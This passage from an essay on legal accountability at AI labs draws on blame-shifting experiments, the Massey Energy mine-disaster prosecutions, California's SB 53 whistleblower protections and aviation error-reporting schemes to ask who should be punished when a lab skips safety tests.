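British prosecutors have done worse. The Serious Fraud Office has convicted only one individual in connection with the deferred prosecution agreements it has made over twelve years, according to Mondaq's *What Is to Come From the SFO in 2026*.

Antitrust is an exception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025) lists more individuals than companies for every year from 2016 to 2025, with 29 people and five companies in 2025. This is probably because the managers who set prices often make the illegal agreement themselves, so one person has both the authority and the guilty knowledge. At an AI lab, one person may have the authority and another the knowledge.

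### Delegating a decision and the blame for it

Companies may also benefit from a habit of judgement unrelated to law. For *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each point worth about $2.40. One student, the decision-maker, could either give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split, with 9 points each for themselves and a second student and 1 point each for the other two. In some versions, the decision-maker could hand the choice to the second student, who could not refuse it. After the split was chosen, one of the other two students, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points in total from the others.

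| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the decision-maker | Average points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decision-maker delegated, and the second student chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decision-maker could only be fair or delegate, and the second student chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The decision-maker left it to a computerised die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

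Delegating therefore removed more than two-thirds of the decision-maker's punishment. Students seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent delegated when punishment was possible and only 17 per cent when it was not. Delegating also earned the most, an expected 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, delegation became more common, but the punishers showed no sign of learning to recognise the tactic.

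The experiment cannot show that prosecutors or the public treat companies the same way. The second student chose freely and earned as much from the unfair split as the decision-maker did, so punishing that student more was not obviously a mistake. An employee usually works under orders and gets a much smaller share of the profit. The students also saw exactly who had chosen what, whereas the main difficulty in a company is finding that out.

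The evaluation lead could choose which tests to drop but not whether to drop any. A follow-up study, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), comes closer to her position because the second person could choose only between two unfair outcomes. That person still received more punishment than when the decision-maker chose directly, and the decision-maker received less. Delegation does not always protect the decision-maker, though. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, decision-makers had a spokesperson announce an unfair decision that they had made themselves, and recipients punished both people more heavily. An executive probably gains more by leaving a subordinate some small choice than by having the subordinate announce the executive's decision.

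### How a company can steer the blame

After a serious incident, the company usually investigates first. It chooses the investigators, the questions and the order in which they search people's messages. In *Scapegoating*, the lawyer Laurent Cohen-Tanugi argues that this is unfair to the mid-level staff who carry out a policy. The company can protect its senior management by naming those staff, and prosecutors get someone to charge. Senior executives can also more easily avoid leaving a trace of their instructions. Cohen-Tanugi supports this with a hypothetical case and no data, but Garrett also worries that companies may throw lower-level employees "under the bus".

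A company that wants leniency has a strong reason to identify somebody. A U.S. Department of Justice policy defines full cooperation as disclosing all relevant, non-privileged facts about everyone involved in the misconduct. A department-wide policy replaced earlier ones in March 2026. Mondaq's *DOJ Solidifies Its Universal Policy for Corporate Cooperation Credits* explains that a company that reports itself may get a much smaller fine even if prosecutors do not drop the case. The duty to disclose covers both executives and engineers. But if the engineers wrote everything down and the executives spoke by telephone, even an honest company will have more to disclose about the engineers.

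Employees can rarely refuse to answer questions from the company's lawyers, who represent the company rather than them, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse. In a case about interest-rate rigging at Deutsche Bank, Judge Colleen McMahon found that the bank's outside lawyers had questioned a trader, Gavin Black, on the government's instructions. Because he would have lost his job by refusing, she treated the interviews as the government's own, according to NYU's *U.S. v. Connolly* (2019). Prosecutors therefore could not use his answers against him, but she denied him relief because she found that they had not done so (NYU). An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2022 for other reasons. McMahon's ruling gives little protection to employees whose company questions them on its own initiative.

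The company may also pay for the employee's lawyer. Cohen-Tanugi complains that some employers supply one of their regular law firms, limit its budget and do not mention the conflict of interest. An employer that refuses to pay can harm the employee even more, since few engineers can afford a long criminal defence. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of tax-fraud charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG, because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' lawyers. The fairest arrangement is for the company to pay for a lawyer chosen by the employee.

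### From a miner to the chief executive

Prosecutors can resist these pressures by working up the chain of command. They did so after an explosion on 5 April 2010 killed 29 men at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy, whose chief executive was Don Blankenship. According to WGBH's *Ex-Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years* (2012), four foremen had faced misdemeanour charges in an earlier mining case, but no executives were charged. The Upper Big Branch investigation lasted more than five years and ended with five convictions.

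| Person | Position | Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Harrah | Miner | Faking a foreman's licence | 10 months |
| Hughie Elbert Stover | Security chief | False statements and obstructing the investigation | 3 years |
| Gary May | Mine superintendent | Conspiracy to impede safety regulators | 21 months |
| David Hughart | Executive at other Massey mines | Conspiracy to impede regulators and to violate safety laws | 42 months |
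| Don Blankenship | Chief executive | Conspiracy to violate safety standards wilfully | 1 year |

Stover had told guards to warn the mine by radio when inspectors arrived. Prosecutors sought a 25-year sentence for him, according to National Law Review. The judge, Irene Berger, said a court should hold someone responsible for deaths only if the evidence supports it, EHS Today reported. May admitted passing on similar warnings about inspectors, ordering someone to falsify a safety record and telling miners to rewire a methane detector to keep a machine running, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*.

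Hughart had not worked at Upper Big Branch. He committed his crimes at another group of Massey mines, EHS Today's *Another Massey Energy Official Sentenced on Federal Criminal Charges* noted. He agreed to help prosecutors. When Berger asked him in court who else was in the conspiracy, he answered "The CEO", KIOS reported. Blankenship denied wrongdoing.

A grand jury indicted Donald Blankenship in November 2014. Judge Wynn (2017), in *US v. Donald Blankenship*, summarised the evidence for the appeals court. Regulators had recorded 549 violations at the mine in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of them. From mid-2009 a senior safety official warned him that the violations posed serious risks. Blankenship told supervisors to "run coal" instead of building ventilation structures. He also told Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine, that it was cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the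 fines than to comply. Less than two months before the explosion, Massey reduced the mine's staff, although employees had told Blankenship that understaffing was a main cause of the violations.

In December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship only of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanour. It acquitted him of the felonies, which included securities fraud and making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Prosecutors had also accused him of conspiring to defraud the mine regulators, the crime to which May had pleaded guilty, but the jury did not convict him of it. Prosecutors did not charge him with causing the explosion. His year in prison and $250,000 fine were the most the law allowed. In 2021 the appeals court found that the government had wrongly withheld documents from him, but it let the conviction stand because the documents would probably not have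 changed the verdict (Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021)).

Prosecutors proved the case without showing that Blankenship intended any particular violation. The statute punishes a mine operator who "willfully" breaks a safety standard, and Wynn held that this includes reckless disregard. Someone who carries on despite repeated warnings can be guilty even if they would have preferred fewer violations, just as a driver who knowingly takes out a car with broken brakes is guilty. Under that standard, an AI executive who read daily reports of skipped tests and kept demanding faster releases would face a serious risk of conviction.

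But most executives don't run their companies as Blankenship did. He received production reports every half-hour and recorded many of his telephone calls. David Uhlmann, a law professor and former environmental crimes prosecutor, doubted that many other senior executives would be so closely involved, according to Portside's *Donald Blankenship Sentenced to a Year in Prison in Mine Safety Case* (2016). The invented lab's chief executive, who saw no test results, would have been much safer from prosecution.

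Working upwards also had drawbacks. Blanchard, who ran the mine where May was superintendent, was not among the five people convicted. He testified after prosecutors threatened to charge him, and under cross-examination he denied conspiring with Blankenship. The security chief, the superintendent and the executive from the other mines all received longer sentences than the chief executive, mostly because deceiving investigators or regulators was a felony and conspiring to break mine safety rules was not. If AI laws follow the same pattern, an engineer who lies about a missing test could face years in prison, while the executive who made the test impossible risks one year or a fine.

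### Maps, certificates and a defence for those who objected

British banks already have to keep a map of what each senior manager is responsible for. A lab's map could still mislead people if it made the safety head responsible for testing and nobody responsible for the launch date, so it has to show who controls the schedule, the testing budget and the final approval. If the law makes the chief executive responsible for anything left off the map, the company gains nothing by leaving gaps. A powerful founder with no official post is harder to include, but British company law has a possible model in the "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to following.

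If the law requires the top decision-maker to certify, as the first version of SB 1047 did, that person can easily pass the responsibility to subordinates. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, many began collecting signed certificates from the managers below them. These certificates have some value because they record what people told their superiors, but they also let the chief executive rely on the managers' signatures and give prosecutors a list of lower-ranking people to pursue. It would be better to make the chief executive answer specific questions, such as which planned tests did not run, who shortened the review, and whether anyone asked for more time. The invented lab's chief executive could not have answered the first question honestly without discovering the two missing tests.

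Staff who objected to a shortcut, or had no authority to prevent it, need a separate defence. Cohen-Tanugi points out that when an employee resists an improper instruction but stays in the job, prosecutors can treat the protest as proof that the employee knew it was wrong. A statute could instead make a prompt, honest objection a defence for anyone who could not stop the release. The company might respond by giving every engineer a nominal right to halt a launch, so a court would have to ask whether anyone had ever used that right and what happened to them.

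Such a defence should not protect someone who hides the problem. May might have said that he was under pressure to produce coal, but miners depended on that methane detector. The evaluation lead should have a defence if she tells the safety head that two tests are missing, but not if she writes that all eight ran. Employees may also start sending objections to everything to protect themselves. That would be a nuisance, but an executive who ignored many objections would at least have to explain why.

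### Investigators and records the company does not control

An independent investigation protects junior staff only if it covers management's decisions, and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach did not. Instead of the company, a regulator or board members who had no part in the release could set the questions. Even then, the report may not name individuals, as happened with the federal report on the Uber crash. US law also bars the use of federal accident reports like that one as evidence in civil claims for damages. This makes witnesses more willing to talk, but lawyers then have to prove the facts again.

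A duty to preserve records can fall on the wrong person. At Massey, the security chief was accused of ordering the destruction of documents. Managers who expect an inquiry can also avoid creating records by phoning or using messages that delete themselves. The person who approves a release or shortens a review should therefore have to record the reasons at the time, and a court could count a missing record against that person. It would be unfair to count it against an engineer who was not at the meeting.

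### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

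If a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The company can try to prove this by citing breaches of its information policy, which most employees who gather evidence will have come close to committing.

The law also doesn't cover contractors hired to run tests, and it may not cover a product manager who notices that the review has shrunk, because safety is not part of the job. The list of protected disclosures doesn't include telling an outside evaluator, which matters because one of the OpenAI researchers dismissed in 2026 said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.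 A chatbot's danger to individual teenagers would not qualify, so an employee worried about it would need to show that the developer had broken the Act, for example by ignoring its own framework.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation by their employer, but not from prosecution. If the evaluation lead reports that she dropped two tests to meet a deadline, the company cannot legally punish her for speaking up, but she has also confessed to something a prosecutor could use against her. Whistleblower protection would work much better if staff who object also had a legal defence.

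### The safety officer who cannot stop a release

A lab may also appoint a safety officer with an impressive title and no power over releases. When something goes wrong, the public, and perhaps the prosecutor, will look for the person whose job was safety. The powerlessness defence in *Park* would help such an officer in court. Under a reasonable-steps standard, the officer would need to show that they had used whatever influence they had by warning the executives and the board in writing.

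Massey had somebody a little like this in Bill Ross, its manager of technical services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*, Ross testified that he had warned Blankenship that ignoring or deceiving the regulators could end in a fatal accident. Ross was a prosecution witness, not a defendant. His warning didn't protect the miners, but it helped convict Blankenship.

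Giving the safety officer real power would be better. British financial rules require a firm's money-laundering reporting officer to have enough authority, independence, resources and information to do the job. An AI law could go further and forbid a release unless the safety officer signs off on it or a named executive overrules the officer in writing and sends the reasons to the board. The executive would then be responsible for the risk the officer refused to accept.

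Companies could undermine the officer's role by appointing someone compliant or by tying the officer's bonus to launch dates. Requiring board approval for the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal would make that harder. An officer who has real power but signs without asking questions is not a scapegoat, and would deserve much the same treatment as Carlos Abarca at TSB.

### Fear of punishment and honest reporting

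Safety researchers have a more basic objection to punishing individuals, which is that frightened people hide their mistakes. Most accidents follow smaller failures that hurt nobody, and an organisation can learn from those only if someone reports them. Some evidence comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own errors. Reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in the system's first year. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, but controllers had evidently been leaving many errors unreported.

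In Blankenship's appeal, coal industry trade associations made a related argument that if recklessness were enough for a conviction, mine operators would avoid detailed oversight of safety so they wouldn't learn of violations. Wynn replied that recklessness includes closing one's eyes to a safety rule, so avoiding oversight would be no defence. That answers the argument for executives, who have a duty to oversee the work, but it is less reassuring about an engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake nobody else has noticed.

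Aviation regulators have tried to encourage people to report ordinary mistakes without protecting those who were reckless. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. European law similarly protects aviation staff who report an occurrence, unless they broke the rules wilfully or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

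Honest errors are hard to tell apart from recklessness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour matters more than where it is drawn. If a lab's own managers decide which errors were honest, they can forgive the product head for cutting the review and call the evaluation lead reckless for dropping two tests. An outside body should decide, as NASA's separation from the regulator suggests.

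Copying the aviation rules unchanged would still leave the evaluation lead exposed. She dropped the tests deliberately because she could not otherwise meet a deadline that someone else had set. The American scheme would protect a tester who forgot to run a test but not one who chose which test to drop. A scheme for AI labs would also have to cover staff who promptly report a shortcut that their superiors left them no way to avoid.
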